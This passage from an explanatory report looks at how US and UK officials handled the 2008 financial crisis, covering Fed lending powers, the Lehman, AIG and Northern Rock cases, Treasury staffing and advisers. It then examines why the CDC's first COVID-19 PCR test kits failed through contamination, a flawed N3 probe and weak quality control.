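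Other decisions that weekend made bankruptcy harder to avoid. The Fed refused to let Lehman's London subsidiary borrow from the overnight programme, although a week later it let the London subsidiaries of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch do so. On the Sunday that Lehman's sale fell through, the Board widened the range of collateral investment banks could use, according to Federal Reserve minutes. But Lehman's New York subsidiary could pledge only assets it had held on the previous Friday, so it could not gather collateral from the rest of the group. Ball concludes that Paulson in effect made the decision, although he had no legal say over Fed loans, and that Paulson, who had said "I can't be Mr. Bailout," was tired of criticism over earlier rescues.

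The lack of a memo is weaker evidence than usual, because lawyers and officials mostly talked in person or by telephone that weekend. But the officials have had years to produce a figure for the shortfall and have not done so. It looks as though nobody worked out whether a loan would be lawful before deciding against it. It is still uncertain whether the loan would have been lawful, and even less certain that it would have saved the firm. Swagel, who defends the decision, accepts that the Fed could in principle have lent against the assets Lehman had not already pledged, but thinks this would only have made the collapse more orderly. New York Fed staff had been inside Lehman since March, so they could have valued its collateral for this purpose months earlier.

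### Loans that critics thought went too far

Other critics accused the Fed of doing too much. After the Bear rescue, Paul Volcker, a former Fed chairman, said that the Fed had gone to "the very edge of its lawful and implied powers". Wallach, who quotes him in Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis*, finds the improvisation of March understandable but objects that officials never settled on clear principles afterwards. Geithner's defence, in testimony that CNN published, was that Congress had put the lending power in the Act "for a reason".

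The sharpest legal objection concerns Maiden Lane, a company that the New York Fed created to hold Bear's doubtful assets. The Fed lent it $28.8 billion, and JPMorgan lent it about $1 billion and agreed to take the first losses. A critic at the Cato Institute finds no precedent and no apparent authority in the Act for such a company. The Fed's lawyers reply that Reserve Banks may do whatever is incidental to making a lawful loan, and that holding the assets separately let the Fed control their sale. Maiden Lane repaid the Fed with interest, but that shows only that the Fed's judgement of the collateral turned out well in a market that later recovered.

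AIG passed the security test because it could pledge shares in its insurance companies, many of them healthy. Ball points out that nobody knew what those shares were worth. The Fed also took about 79 percent of AIG's stock as a condition of the loan, and some shareholders sued. A trial judge ruled in 2015 that the Fed had no power to take the stock, but awarded no damages. Two years later an appeals court threw out that ruling because the claim belonged to AIG, not its shareholders, so no court has settled whether the Fed had that power.

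Perhaps the Fed's most inventive reading of the Act came in October 2008, when it began to buy commercial paper, the short-term debt that large companies issue to cover wages and other running costs. Much of it had no collateral. The Fed's lawyers reasoned that a guarantee is a kind of insurance, so the Fed charged issuers of unsecured paper an extra fee, pooled the fees to cover defaults, and counted the pool as the guarantee that the Act required. Ball thinks the fee rested on doubtful assumptions about how many companies would default. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* counts six such programmes for whole markets, plus tailored help for four firms: AIG, Bear Stearns, Citigroup and Bank of America.

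### An old fund for a new run

Lehman's failure also started a run on money market funds, which invest in short-term debt and aim to keep each share worth one dollar. One large fund had lent to Lehman, and its shares fell below a dollar. Between 5 and 19 September investors withdrew about $200 billion from these funds, more than 7 percent of their assets. The funds stopped buying commercial paper, and companies began telling the Treasury they might not be able to pay their staff.

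The Treasury had no power designed to stop a run on money market funds, but it controlled the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress had set up in the Gold Reserve Act of 1934 to steady the dollar's value abroad. Its lawyers argued that stopping the run would protect the dollar, because the run could spread to other countries and forced sales by the funds would damage the economy and so weaken the currency. On 19 September the Treasury announced that, for a fee, it would buy a participating fund's assets at cost plus interest if the fund needed cash to repay its investors.

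The guarantee had $50 billion behind it and covered an industry more than fifty times that size. It worked because investors who believed in it had no reason to withdraw. No more funds failed, so the Treasury kept the fees. Banks complained, with some justification, that their competitors now had a government guarantee. But Wallach found almost no strong criticism of the legal reasoning, even from academics who usually insist on the letter of the law. They would probably have objected more if the guarantee had cost $50 billion.

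Paulson had set a limit on this sort of improvisation two days earlier, when he told his staff that he would not look for a loophole to spend huge sums on the banks, such as the $300 billion that Congress had approved in July for refinancing mortgages. He wanted Congress to explicitly approve a rescue on that scale.

### Asking Congress

The Treasury could have asked Congress for a new law earlier. By the spring of 2008 its staff had already written down the main options, all of which required one. Swagel gives several reasons why the Treasury did not ask. The economy was still growing, and the government was only starting to send out tax rebates to support it. The Democratic leaders of Congress distrusted the Bush administration. Officials also thought that Congress could not create so large a fund without the Treasury having to use it immediately. Paulson and Bernanke would have had to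 say that the financial system was close to collapse, and by the time they could truthfully say so, it might have been too late.

The Treasury never made the request, so Swagel's confident claim about how Congress would have answered is a guess, and one that favors his old department. Congress did act before a collapse in one case. On 13 July, with shares in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac falling, Paulson asked for power to support the two mortgage companies and, if necessary, take control of them. Congress passed the law on 30 July, and the government took them over on 7 September. But the companies were visibly in trouble by July, which fits Swagel's view that Congress needed a visible emergency.

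Paulson and Bernanke made the larger request on the night of Thursday 18 September. The three-page proposal that followed on Saturday would have provided $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets and barred courts from reviewing the Treasury secretary's decisions. Congress removed the ban on court review and added several layers of oversight, but the House of Representatives voted the bill down on 29 September. The S&P 500 share index fell almost 9 percent that day. An amended version of the bill became law on 3 October, fifteen days after the request.

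That was very quick for Congress, but commercial paper markets worsened and share prices fell throughout. Swagel thinks the request itself did some damage, because Americans heard the two men warn of economic disaster and then watched Congress reject the remedy. He also believes Congress would have refused if Paulson had asked to buy stakes in banks. The final law nonetheless allowed the Treasury to buy any financial instrument whose purchase the secretary, after consulting the Fed chairman, judged necessary for financial stability. Bank shares met that definition, and within two weeks the Treasury was offering to buy them.

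### What Congress took away

The same law barred the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money market funds again, and the power to buy assets expired two years later. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, the Fed may make emergency loans only through programmes open to many borrowers, with the Treasury secretary's approval, and may not use them to save a failing firm. The rule that let the Fed approve emergency loans with a governor missing is still in force, as the Federal Reserve's *Emergency Credit* page explains.

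Congress also restricted the FDIC. In October 2008 the agency had stretched its systemic-risk exception to cover the whole banking system and guaranteed banks' new debt. Under the U.S. Code, it can do that again only if two-thirds of its board and two-thirds of the Fed's board approve written findings that markets are short of cash and that inaction would do serious harm, and Congress then consents.

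In exchange, the government gained the power to wind down a large failing financial firm outside bankruptcy, at the industry's expense, which was the power it had most obviously lacked in 2008.

Alvarez and colleagues think Congress went too far in limiting rescues. They accept that limits may make firms and their lenders more careful, but they would prefer wide powers with strict rules on when officials may use them, because waiting for Congress takes time. As former officials, they can be expected to want more power for their old agencies, but the fifteen days in 2008 support their point about delay. Under the 2010 rules, the Fed could not have made its loans to Bear Stearns or AIG. Officials would have had to rely on the new power to wind down firms, which was still untested when the three lawyers wrote in 2018.

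## Staff, prepared plans and hired advisers at the two treasuries

The rescue law Congress passed on 3 October 2008 gave the US Treasury $700 billion and permission to buy almost any financial instrument with it. The Treasury still needed a detailed plan for spending the money and people who could run the fund. It had written down options for a general rescue but had never carried one out. The British Treasury had faced a similar shortage of plans and staff a year earlier, after a run on the mortgage bank Northern Rock. By the autumn of 2008 it had nationalised a bank and learned a good deal from how long that took.

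### The ten-page plan

When Paulson became Treasury secretary in summer 2006, he told his staff to prepare for a financial crisis. He argued that a long period of easy credit had left many firms unprepared for a shock. Swagel writes that the staff considered terrorist attacks, power blackouts, a large national default, heavy losses at hedge funds and the failure of a major financial firm. They prepared only broad outlines of a response, since the details would depend on the event. Paulson also revived a working group from the time of the 1987 crash, so that the heads of the Treasury, the Fed, the SEC and the futures regulator met regularly.

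The collapse of Bear Stearns in March 2008 made the planning more specific. That month Treasury staff wrote down four options: buy troubled assets, insure them, put capital into financial firms, or refinance mortgages on a huge scale to improve the assets themselves. In April Swagel and another adviser, Neel Kashkari, went with Paulson to show Bernanke a paper called "Break the Glass: Bank Recapitalization Plan". Kashkari later described it as ten pages with six or eight ideas, "No details, just concepts" (quoted in McCormick 2023, *Break the Glass*).

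The paper settled which kinds of action the Treasury and the Fed would consider. That probably saved a few days, because Paulson could ask Congress for a fund on 18 September, three days after Lehman's bankruptcy, without first asking his staff what a fund might do. But the paper did not settle how the Treasury would price a security that nobody was trading, which firms could sell, who would run the purchases or what the law should say.

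The Treasury had political reasons for not taking a bill to Congress that spring, but it could still draft one. Staff could also have tried out an asset auction on paper, with invented banks and prices, to see how long it would take. The risk was that word of this work would leak. In Frontline's interview *Michele Davis*, the Treasury's head of public affairs recalled that Paulson and Bernanke told Congress they lacked the powers to deal with a failing investment bank, but avoided repeating it every day because it would scare people. Swagel also blames "chronic disorganization" inside the Treasury, which he counts among the hurdles officials created for themselves.

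A more detailed proposal did prove useful, 17 months after staff wrote it. In October 2007 the Treasury worked out a scheme to prevent foreclosures, when Congress was reluctant to help people who had borrowed too much. By Swagel's account, the interest subsidy that the Obama administration introduced in March 2009 was a refinement of that scheme.

### Why the money went into shares

Paulson had asked for the fund to buy troubled assets. Critics objected that the banks needed capital, and buying assets adds capital only if the Treasury pays more than they are worth. A bank that owns $100 of assets and owes $96 has $4 of capital. If the Treasury buys $4 of its mortgage securities at what they are worth, the bank swaps one asset for another and still has $4 of capital. If the Treasury instead spends the $4 on new shares in the bank, the bank has $104 of assets, still owes $96, and has $8 of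 capital.

Buying assets also requires a price for each one, and even potential buyers with teams of specialists had struggled to value Lehman's assets over a weekend. If it bought shares instead, the Treasury could offer every bank the same terms.

Swagel attributes the change of course to worsening markets. He thinks Congress would have refused to authorize buying stakes in banks because House Republicans would have opposed it, and Democrats would not have voted for anything so unpopular without them. That explains why Paulson did not openly ask for capital, but not why the Treasury learned only in October that it could not buy assets fast enough, since staff had listed both options in March.

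British officials compared the same two options in the last week of September and preferred to put capital into the banks. They judged that asset purchases would be more complex and take longer, and they worried that announcing a badly specified scheme would unsettle the markets. They worked out the details in the first week of October and announced on 8 October that £50 billion was available, less than a week before the Americans made their own offer. This account comes from *Maintaining financial stability across the United Kingdom’s banking system* (2009), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament.

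The British Treasury's later attempt to deal with bad assets suggests that its officials had been right about how long this would take. In January 2009 it agreed in principle to insure nearly £600 billion of assets held by the banks Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and Lloyds. Most of the staff the Treasury had added by then worked on the scheme. The negotiations lasted until November, when Lloyds dropped out and the total fell to just over £280 billion.

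The law created an Office of Financial Stability inside the Treasury to run the American fund. Paulson put Kashkari in charge of the office, which had no staff of its own at the start. The rest of the department was already tired. Davis remembered colleagues working every weekend from the middle of August until just before Thanksgiving. Buying shares on standard terms was probably one of the few programmes that such an office could have started quickly. McCormick puts the money invested in the banking system at roughly $245 billion, spread across more than 700 institutions.

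### The exercise of 2004

The British had gone further than the Americans by rehearsing. From 2004 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated banks, ran exercises on events such as a cyber attack, a flu pandemic and various financial crises. In one of the earliest, they considered what they could do if a major financial firm ran short of cash. According to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), officials wrote afterwards that thinking was relatively undeveloped on how to handle a large insolvent firm and whose job it would be. By 2005 the three bodies had concluded that the law allowed them only to let such a firm fail or bail it out, and that these options would not be enough in a crisis.

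The exercise found the gap three years before officials needed to fill it, but nobody had a duty or a deadline to act on the finding. The Treasury gave the work low priority while the economy was doing well. In a later review, quoted in City A.M.'s *Treasury*, it explained that officials had judged a systemic crisis "highly improbable". After further exercises in December 2006 and March 2007, the three bodies agreed to prepare a consultation on changing the law. They published a first discussion paper in October 2007, a month after the run.

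Northern Rock had become Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender by borrowing from other banks and selling on the mortgages it made. In August 2007 both sources of money began to shrink. On 14 September the company announced that the Bank of England would lend to it, and customers queued outside its branches. They withdrew £4.6 billion in a few days. On 17 September the Treasury announced that it would guarantee deposits. This ended the queues, but customers withdrew another £4.4 billion by the end of the month.

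Officials now had to work through the choices the exercise had warned them about. If Northern Rock entered ordinary insolvency, its depositors would wait months for their money like other creditors, and the Treasury and its advisers estimated that taxpayers could lose between £2 billion and £10 billion. The government had no power to nationalise a bank and no draft law to create one. In September the Treasury assigned a team to work on public ownership as a fallback, a decision the auditors called timely. Parliament passed the law in February 2008, and the government took over the bank on 22 February.

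An earlier law would have given officials a credible alternative to a private sale during the five months when the government was guaranteeing up to £51 billion of Northern Rock's debts and the company's own board was running the sale. It would not have stopped the queues, and the Treasury might still have tried to find a private buyer first, because it feared that nationalisation would damage Britain's reputation as a financial centre. During those five months, Northern Rock made £1.8 billion of loans that let customers borrow up to 125 percent of a property's value. About £1 billion of this honoured earlier commitments, and the company tightened its terms in the autumn. The auditors thought the Treasury could have tried to attach conditions to its support.

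### Seventeen people, then 120

Before the run, one senior official and a team of 16 handled most of the British Treasury's work on financial stability. Staff numbers grew slowly for a year, then very quickly.

| Date | Treasury staff |
|---|---|
| Before the run, 2007 | 17 on financial stability |
| Mid-October 2007 | About 24 on Northern Rock |
| February 2008 | About 20 on financial stability |
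| May 2009 | Just under 120 on financial stability |
| End of September 2009 | About 108 on support for banks |

These counts come from the National Audit Office. Mortgage Solutions (2012) later repeated a Telegraph report that only three Treasury staff were working on financial stability in September 2008, and that the department then raised the number to 30. The figure of three is hard to reconcile with the National Audit Office's counts for any date after the summer of 2007, and it may refer to one small group within the team.

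Members of Parliament asked the Treasury to review its own management of the financial crisis. The review team, led by Sharon White, consulted more than 150 people from over 50 organisations (HM Treasury, 2012). One official told the team that the department should have had "five teams and 100 people, not two teams with 30". Another described working from seven in the morning until ten or eleven at night, seven days a week, while constantly asking for more people. White's team thought the Treasury should have reached its 2009 peak staffing in the summer of 2008 (Keighley, 2012, *Treasury ‘didn’t see crisis coming’ report reveals*). The Treasury recruited most of its extra staff only after October, when it had already bailed out the largest banks.

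The Treasury had too few people working on Northern Rock, and most of them had no background in banking and learned on the job, though some had worked on the rescue of the nuclear company British Energy. The team had three successive leaders between August 2007 and the summer of 2008, with a gap before the third arrived. Outsiders praised the officials' talent but found the turnover difficult, because each newcomer had to learn a fast-moving subject. It helped that one of the Treasury's most senior officials was appointed to lead the work from October 2007 until nationalisation, because bidders and banks then knew whom to ask.

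The Treasury had long had high staff turnover. In *The capabilities of finance ministries* (Welham 2016), a former Treasury official describes a department with long-serving leaders and a stream of clever junior staff who leave after a few years. He thinks this may be a sensible response to civil service pay, since the Treasury could never match City salaries, and notes that the department had usually met its objectives. Civil Service World's *Staff key to Treasury crisis response* (2012) quotes White calling instead for deeper expertise, a different career path for specialists and stronger reasons for experienced people to stay. The crisis supports her view more than his, because a bright generalist can learn a subject in three months, but in October 2008 the Treasury had about a week.

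The lesson about planning did not last either. Some years later a parliamentary committee found an "urgent gap" in the Treasury's preparation for another crash, according to Financial Reporter's *PASC*. The national risk register covered pandemic flu but not financial or economic risks.

### How the FDIC closes a bank

Unlike either treasury, the FDIC had a permanent staff whose ordinary work includes closing banks. Davis told Frontline that, in the familiar pattern, a bank shuts on Friday night, the FDIC's staff arrive, and the bank reopens on Monday morning.

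FDIC staff do much of the work while a failing bank is still open. They value its loans and deposits and invite other banks to bid in confidence, so a buyer is usually ready when the authority that licensed the bank closes it on a Friday. Over the weekend some staff balance the accounts, some take charge of the loans and buildings, and others transfer records to the buyer or answer depositors' questions. Customers return on Monday to the same branches under a new owner. The teams follow standard procedures and get much of their practice on small banks, where a mistake does limited damage.

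Northern Rock could not have been closed over a weekend, even with practice. The bank closed accounts by hand, and it estimated that repaying all its depositors would take 10 to 12 weeks, with errors in about a quarter of cases. The Treasury had to have the bank's computer systems improved before a quick closure was possible.

A year later the British dealt with a failing bank over a weekend, much as the FDIC does. On Saturday 27 September 2008 the FSA decided that Bradford & Bingley, a mortgage bank with more than three million savings accounts, could no longer take deposits. By Monday the Spanish-owned bank Abbey National had bought Bradford & Bingley's deposits and branches in a competition run by the Treasury, and the government had taken over the rest. Officials had been watching Bradford & Bingley for months, had already looked into possible buyers, and could use the law passed for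 Northern Rock.

They could prepare in this way only for banks they expected to fail. In early 2008 the FSA's list of banks at risk included Bradford & Bingley and the country's largest mortgage lender, HBOS, for which the authorities began to make plans that March. At the start of October, Treasury papers still described RBS's capital as reasonably strong, but noted its growing dependence on short-term loans. Within a week RBS needed secret emergency lending, which peaked at £36.6 billion. Officials did have a general list of possible responses to any failing bank, which they had drawn up in March. In rising order of severity, it ran from relaxing the bank's regulatory requirements, through a sale, loans, guarantees and share purchases, to public ownership. Unlike the American paper, the British list consisted mostly of steps that officials already had the power to take.

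### What the advisers were paid for

Both treasuries hired outside advisers, as almost any government would have. To use advisers well, a government needs enough expertise of its own to choose, direct and check them. Procurement specialists call such a government an informed buyer.

The US Treasury's work on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac went fairly well. In late July 2008 it hired Morgan Stanley to help it better understand the two companies' finances. Officials had about a month to gather information and decide what they wanted before the takeover on 7 September. Davis recalled very little commotion in the markets the next morning. Although she was the department's spokeswoman, her account is plausible because the advisers had a defined question and the officials had time to think about the answer.

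The British Treasury had similar success with Morgan Stanley at Bradford & Bingley, paying the firm a fixed £1.5 million to advise on the transfer and sale. The firm shared its financial models, so officials could see how it reached its conclusions. It also helped that the Treasury could appoint the law firm Slaughter & May in September 2007 from a list of suppliers that had already competed for their places, though it agreed to pay 15 percent above the guideline rates for lawyers on call.

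Goldman Sachs's appointment at Northern Rock was much less orderly. The Treasury interviewed three investment banks at short notice in late September 2007 and chose Goldman, which started work that month. They signed a letter of engagement on 2 November and agreed fees only in January 2008. The agreement provided for £300,000 a month and a success fee of up to £4 million, but did not define success. Goldman received £3.85 million, including £2 million for advice on a plan to finance a private sale with government-backed bonds. The Treasury rejected the private bids and nationalised Northern Rock.

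The problem with the Treasury's contract with Goldman was what the fee depended on. A fee that depends on completing a sale gives an adviser a reason to favour selling, and one that depends on the client's goodwill gives it a reason to agree with the client. These incentives are not evidence that anyone at Goldman slanted their advice, but officials who knew less about bank sales than their adviser would have found it hard to tell. The price was not outrageous, and European procurement rules allowed the Treasury to skip a full competition in an emergency.

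The Treasury repeated the mistake a year later, in October 2008, when it needed banking advisers for the wider rescue. It received five proposals and appointed two banks within four days. It gave them retainers of £200,000 a month for a year and offered success fees of up to £5.8 million, again without defining success and with payment at its own discretion. The National Audit Office accepted that a crisis may call for a retainer but thought it should be short, and said that departments should not agree to success fees if they cannot define success.

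Conflicts of interest are difficult to avoid in a banking crisis because most people who understand banks work for them or sell services to them. In an extreme case, JPMorgan valued Bear Stearns's collateral for a loan on which the Fed bore the risk. Britain also borrowed private-sector staff, and about 40 of the people working on bank support in September 2009 were secondees, mostly from the accounting firms PricewaterhouseCoopers and Ernst & Young. A government can ask advisers to disclose their other clients and keep them away from decisions that affect those clients, but it still needs someone on its own staff who would notice an assumption that suits an adviser or its clients.

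Advisers' fees were small compared with the sums at stake. The Treasury expected to spend £107 million on advisers between September 2007 and March 2010 and to recover just under £100 million of it from the banks, while its net cash outlay on shares and loans was about £117 billion. A wrong assumption in the advice could cost far more than an overpriced contract. In February 2008, for example, the Treasury estimated that nationalising Northern Rock would cost a net £1.3 billion in subsidy, against at least £1.9 billion for a private bid. The estimate assumed that the government could later sell the bank for £1.2 billion. If it sold for half that, nationalisation would be no cheaper than the lower bid. The Treasury had other reasons to reject the bids, including doubts about whether the bidders could raise the money, but officials needed to know how much the case for nationalisation depended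 on the assumed sale price.

The Treasury did not test Northern Rock's business plan well enough. The bank's managers had based the plan partly on work for their own failed bid to buy the company. Its main forecast was that house prices would fall by 5 percent in 2008 and then stay level for three years. In March 2008, prices in the futures market, where investors bet on house prices, implied a fall of 8 percent in the first year and 13 percent in the next. A few banks protecting themselves against losses dominated that small market, so its prices may have been too gloomy, but they were still a reason to question the plan. The Treasury had Ernst & Young to advise on the plan, but still approved it on 31 March. House prices fell by 13.5 percent in 2008, and Northern Rock lost £1.4 billion, three times as much as the plan had forecast for a recession.

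## Why the CDC's first COVID test failed

Unlike the two treasuries, which had to learn about banks in the middle of a banking crisis, the CDC already understood viruses. Its scientists finished a test for the new coronavirus on 16 January 2020, six days after the genome appeared, and used it in their own building to confirm the first American case. They failed when they had to make the same test in bulk for other laboratories to run.

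### How the kit worked

A PCR (polymerase chain reaction) test detects a virus by copying a short stretch of its genetic material until there is enough to see. The coronavirus stores its genes as RNA, so an enzyme first converts them to DNA. A machine then heats and cools the mixture dozens of times. *Primers*, pieces of DNA about 20 letters long, attach to the two ends of the chosen stretch, and an enzyme builds new copies between them, at best doubling the number in each cycle. A *probe*, another short piece of DNA, attaches between the primers and carries a dye and a second molecule that keeps the dye dark. The copying enzyme cuts the probe apart as it passes, and the freed dye glows.

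The CDC's instructions counted any glow that crossed a set level within 40 cycles as a positive signal. Forty doublings would turn one molecule into about a trillion, so the test can detect very small amounts of virus, but also a single stray fragment of viral DNA from a neighbouring bench.

The kit tested for three stretches of one viral gene, N1, N2 and N3, and had a separate vial of primers and probe for each. N1 and N2 occur only in the new virus. N3 occurs in SARS-like coronaviruses generally, and the designers included it so that the test would still work if the virus mutated elsewhere. A fourth vial was used to detect a human gene, which showed that the swab had collected a proper sample. If only one or two of the viral targets were detected, the result was inconclusive, and the laboratory had to repeat the test and contact the CDC if the result was the same.

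Before testing any patients, each laboratory had to try the kit on two controls. The positive control contains a synthetic copy of the viral sequences and should always glow. The negative control, usually purified water, should never glow, but in February 2020 it did in many laboratories.

### From the genome to the corrected kit

Three CDC laboratories made the kits. The respiratory virus laboratory, under Stephen Lindstrom, designed the test and checked its components. The Core laboratory, which makes DNA to order for other CDC scientists, produced the primers and probes, together called reagents. A third laboratory packed everything into vials and boxes. Most of the dates below come from the HHS Office of the General Counsel's *Summary of the Findings* (2020) and a majority staff report for the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022).

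| Date (2020) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10–13 January | Core laboratory makes trial reagents from the published genome |
| 14–15 January | Core laboratory also makes synthetic viral DNA, to use as a positive control |
| 23–27 January | Core laboratory makes the reagents for the state kits |
| 28 January | Respiratory virus laboratory receives them for checking |
| 29 January – 1 February | Packing laboratory fills the vials and assembles the kits |
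| 3–4 February | CDC applies for authorisation; FDA grants it the next day |
| 5–6 February | Kits go out to state laboratories; final quality check on the 6th |
| 8 February | First reports of glowing water, mostly in N3 |
| 12 February | First complaint about N1 |
| 26 February | FDA lets laboratories leave out N3 |
| 27 February | New kits from a commercial manufacturer reach the CDC, which sends some to seven laboratories that evening |
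| 5 March | 62 public health laboratories have used the new kits without trouble |

By 21 February, 36 of the 93 laboratories with kits had reported trouble with N3 and six with N1, while seven had got the test to work. Reporting was voluntary, and the CDC heard from only about half of the laboratories. Every laboratory had to try its kit on water first, so they found the faults before anyone used a bad kit on a patient, and the department's lawyers found no evidence of a wrong result. Meanwhile, federal rules kept most other laboratories from providing tests.

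The CDC knew about the fault within three days of shipping the kits, but then took 18 days to get permission for a remedy. It first suspected a manufacturing problem and made replacements, but the N3 component still gave false signals. Lindstrom told the Senate staff that he submitted purchase orders to two commercial manufacturers on 15 February and that the CDC did not place them until the 20th and 21st. One manufacturer delivered within about a week, so placing the orders promptly would probably have saved about five days.

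A quicker remedy was to leave out the vial for N3, which was the subject of most complaints and which the test barely needed. *US CDC Real-Time Reverse Transcription PCR Panel* reports that when 2,437 specimens were reread using only N1 and N2, every positive and negative result stayed the same. The CDC could not have had all that evidence on 8 February, but it had been running the test on patients since January and could have started checking whether N3 was needed.

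### Contamination and a flawed probe

In December 2021, CDC scientists published their explanation of the two faults in *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus* (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues). They compared reagents from the first kits with reagents left over from the CDC's own early trials and, for N3, with some from a commercial supplier. They ran each set with water in place of a sample, then sequenced the DNA in wells that glowed.

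The early N1 reagents never glowed, but the kit reagents glowed in about 2 percent of wells. About a third of the DNA sequences from those wells matched the viral target except for four letters. A synthetic template that the CDC had made at about the time of the kits had the same four changes, while the real virus and the kit's own positive control did not. Later batches of N1 were clean. This is very strong evidence of contamination, because the four changes point to the template as the source of the stray DNA.

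The evidence about where the contamination happened is much weaker. Laboratories normally avoid making reagents and viral DNA in the same place. The Core laboratory agreed to do both because outside manufacturers needed a week or two to supply the viral DNA, and it made them on separate machines in separate rooms. The health department's lawyers thought the respiratory virus laboratory was the likely source, because it had handled positive control material repeatedly and because false signals appeared only after the reagents had been there. Lindstrom blamed the Core laboratory, and said his tests had found traces of contamination in reagents that had never left that laboratory. By January 2021 the lawyers had concluded they could not rule out any of the three laboratories.

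Lee and colleagues sided against Lindstrom, partly because the early reagents were clean. But the Core laboratory made its first reagents before it made any viral DNA, and made the kit reagents afterwards. If the clean sample came from the first batch, it doesn't show whether the laboratory contaminated the later one. The head of the Core laboratory was one of the paper's 25 authors.

N3 had a different fault. In the wells that glowed, Lee and colleagues found the kit's own primers and probes stuck to one another, and no stray viral DNA. One end of the N3 probe matches one end of an N3 primer, so the two can pair up. The enzyme then copies the pair and frees the dye even when no virus is present. Standard design software gives this pairing a score of −10.09, and Lee and colleagues treated −9 or below as a problem. The software would have flagged it, though the warning might not have stood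 out, since the worst N1 pairing scored −8.91.

Lindstrom rejects this explanation too. He notes that commercial manufacturers went on selling N3, and that an employee of one testing company ran it at high volume for a month without trouble. Lee and colleagues' figures help to reconcile the two accounts. N3 gave false signals in 0.5–2 percent of wells with the early or commercial reagents, but in 97 percent with reagents from the kits. The design seems to have had a weakness that caused few problems for careful manufacturers but that something in the CDC's production made far worse. Lee and colleagues do not know what that was, but they suspect that the reagents deteriorated after the CDC combined them in one tube, especially with freezing and thawing. They also found more false signals in older kits. Some of the kits they tested were 21 months old, so the 97 percent may not match what state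 laboratories saw in February 2020.

### The check on 6 February

The respiratory virus laboratory's final quality check should have caught at least the N3 fault. According to NPR's *CDC Report* (2020), which drew on an internal CDC review, the laboratory first followed the wrong procedure. When it followed the right one, on 6 February, a third of the kits failed, but it released the kits anyway.

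Lindstrom disputes the figure of a third. He says the check gave one false signal in N3, which he could not reproduce in five retests, and he puts the failure rates at 2.78 percent for N1 and 5.56 percent for N3. These may be two ways of counting the same thing, because one glowing well is enough to fail a whole kit. Suppose 3 percent of water wells glow falsely and each kit gets 12 wells. The chance that at least one of them glows is

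1 − 0.97^12 ≈ 0.31,

so nearly a third of kits would fail. Five clean retests are also weak evidence against a fault that comes and goes.

The CDC had not set a limit beforehand on how many failures were acceptable, so Lindstrom had to decide while his superiors were pressing for the kits. The department's lawyers found that the kits had gone to the distributor before he approved them. Officials told NPR there was still time for a recall, but that was a harder decision than withholding approval, and it would have meant announcing a failure during an emergency.

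The FDA could not have spotted the problem. It authorised the test two days before the final check, using data from the working version that the CDC ran in its own building. It also reviews a test's accuracy in general and does not inspect each batch.

The laboratory's paperwork made mistakes more likely. Staff had four versions of the quality-control procedure. They used one for a trial batch, put a second in the FDA application, submitted a third for approval to test patients at the CDC, and sent a fourth to state laboratories. NPR's *Early CDC Coronavirus Test Came With Inconsistent Instructions* (2021) reports that the versions listed slightly different chemical concentrations. Officials thought the differences were too small to spoil the test, but saw them as a sign that outdated procedures were circulating.

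### The inspector general's audit

The HHS Office of Inspector General published its audit in October 2023. Between May 2020 and October 2021, its auditors interviewed staff, sent questionnaires, and read emails, draft policies and the earlier investigations. They assessed the CDC against the federal government's standards for internal control, which cover things like who approves what and who checks it. They did not judge the agency's scientific choices or try to establish where the contamination came from.

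The CDC had plans for emergencies but none for making a test. Neither its general emergency plan nor its draft framework for smaller responses mentioned test kits. The respiratory virus laboratory had no procedures for making them either, because its work was research. Stephen Lindstrom, who led the laboratory, borrowed the influenza laboratory's procedures and rewrote them as he went.

Before the pandemic his laboratory had two or three scientists and $200,000 to $300,000 a year. On 15 January he told managers that he needed about 20 more people, with experience in areas including manufacturing, quality control and regulation. He got about 13, some of them part-time. Staff remembered him telephoning other parts of the agency to plead for help.

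The staff shortage slowed the work and also removed a safeguard. Auditors look for *separation of duties*, which means that no one person controls a whole process, so that someone else can notice a mistake. Lindstrom managed the project, worked on every stage of it and then had to find out why the kits had failed. Limited laboratory space removed another safeguard at the Core laboratory, where staff gave up their usual practice of making reagents and viral DNA separately.

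No one above Lindstrom supervised the science either. His plan had no milestones, and the auditors found no record that managers had approved it, although he says they did. His usual supervisor had only an administrative role under the emergency structure. Leaders of his centre said they had trusted the laboratory because most of them were not scientists. When the whole agency took over the response on 21 January, it set up a laboratory task force, which passed on progress reports but did not examine the work.

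The HHS Office of Inspector General has closed all six of its recommendations. It recorded four as implemented in May 2024, covering test-kit procedures, the emergency framework, staffing and space, and oversight, and closed the last two, on document control and laboratory quality systems, in January 2025. The CDC now has a board that reviews new tests for infectious diseases before they leave the agency, and at least three of its scientists must have had no part in developing them. The agency has also begun to sign up laboratory staff for emergency roles in advance. Closing a recommendation means the auditors accept that the new procedures are in place, but it doesn't show how well they would work if the health secretary were demanding kits by the end of the week.

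### Scientific and production expertise

In 2009 Lindstrom ran the team in the CDC's influenza laboratory that developed the test for the H1N1 flu pandemic, and the agency sent it around the world without trouble. That laboratory made a new flu test every year, with trained people and written procedures for each stage. In 2020 he was working in a research laboratory with almost none of that. One case cannot prove much, and a new coronavirus was harder than a new flu. But given his earlier success, it is hard to blame the 2020 failure on a lack of scientific ability.

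Research benefits from trying things and changing methods along the way, but a production laboratory depends on doing the same thing every time, from one current set of instructions, in rooms where material from one job can't contaminate another. The CDC Advisory Committee to the Director's *Review of the Shortcomings of CDC's First COVID-19 Test* (2023), written by outside laboratory experts, reports that a CDC scientist might do basic research in the morning and test patients' samples in the afternoon. It recommends separate space and technical staff for the two kinds of work.

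Someone who neither makes the kits nor has to deliver them also needs to check them. State laboratories did this in February, but only after the kits had gone out nationwide. For a later combined flu and COVID test, the CDC tried the kits in three public health laboratories first. The February reports suggest that such a trial would have caught the problem with the original kits. Even if every laboratory that did not report N3 trouble had a perfect kit, there was about a 77 percent chance that at least one of three laboratories picked at random would have had a bad one. A trial like that takes two or three days.

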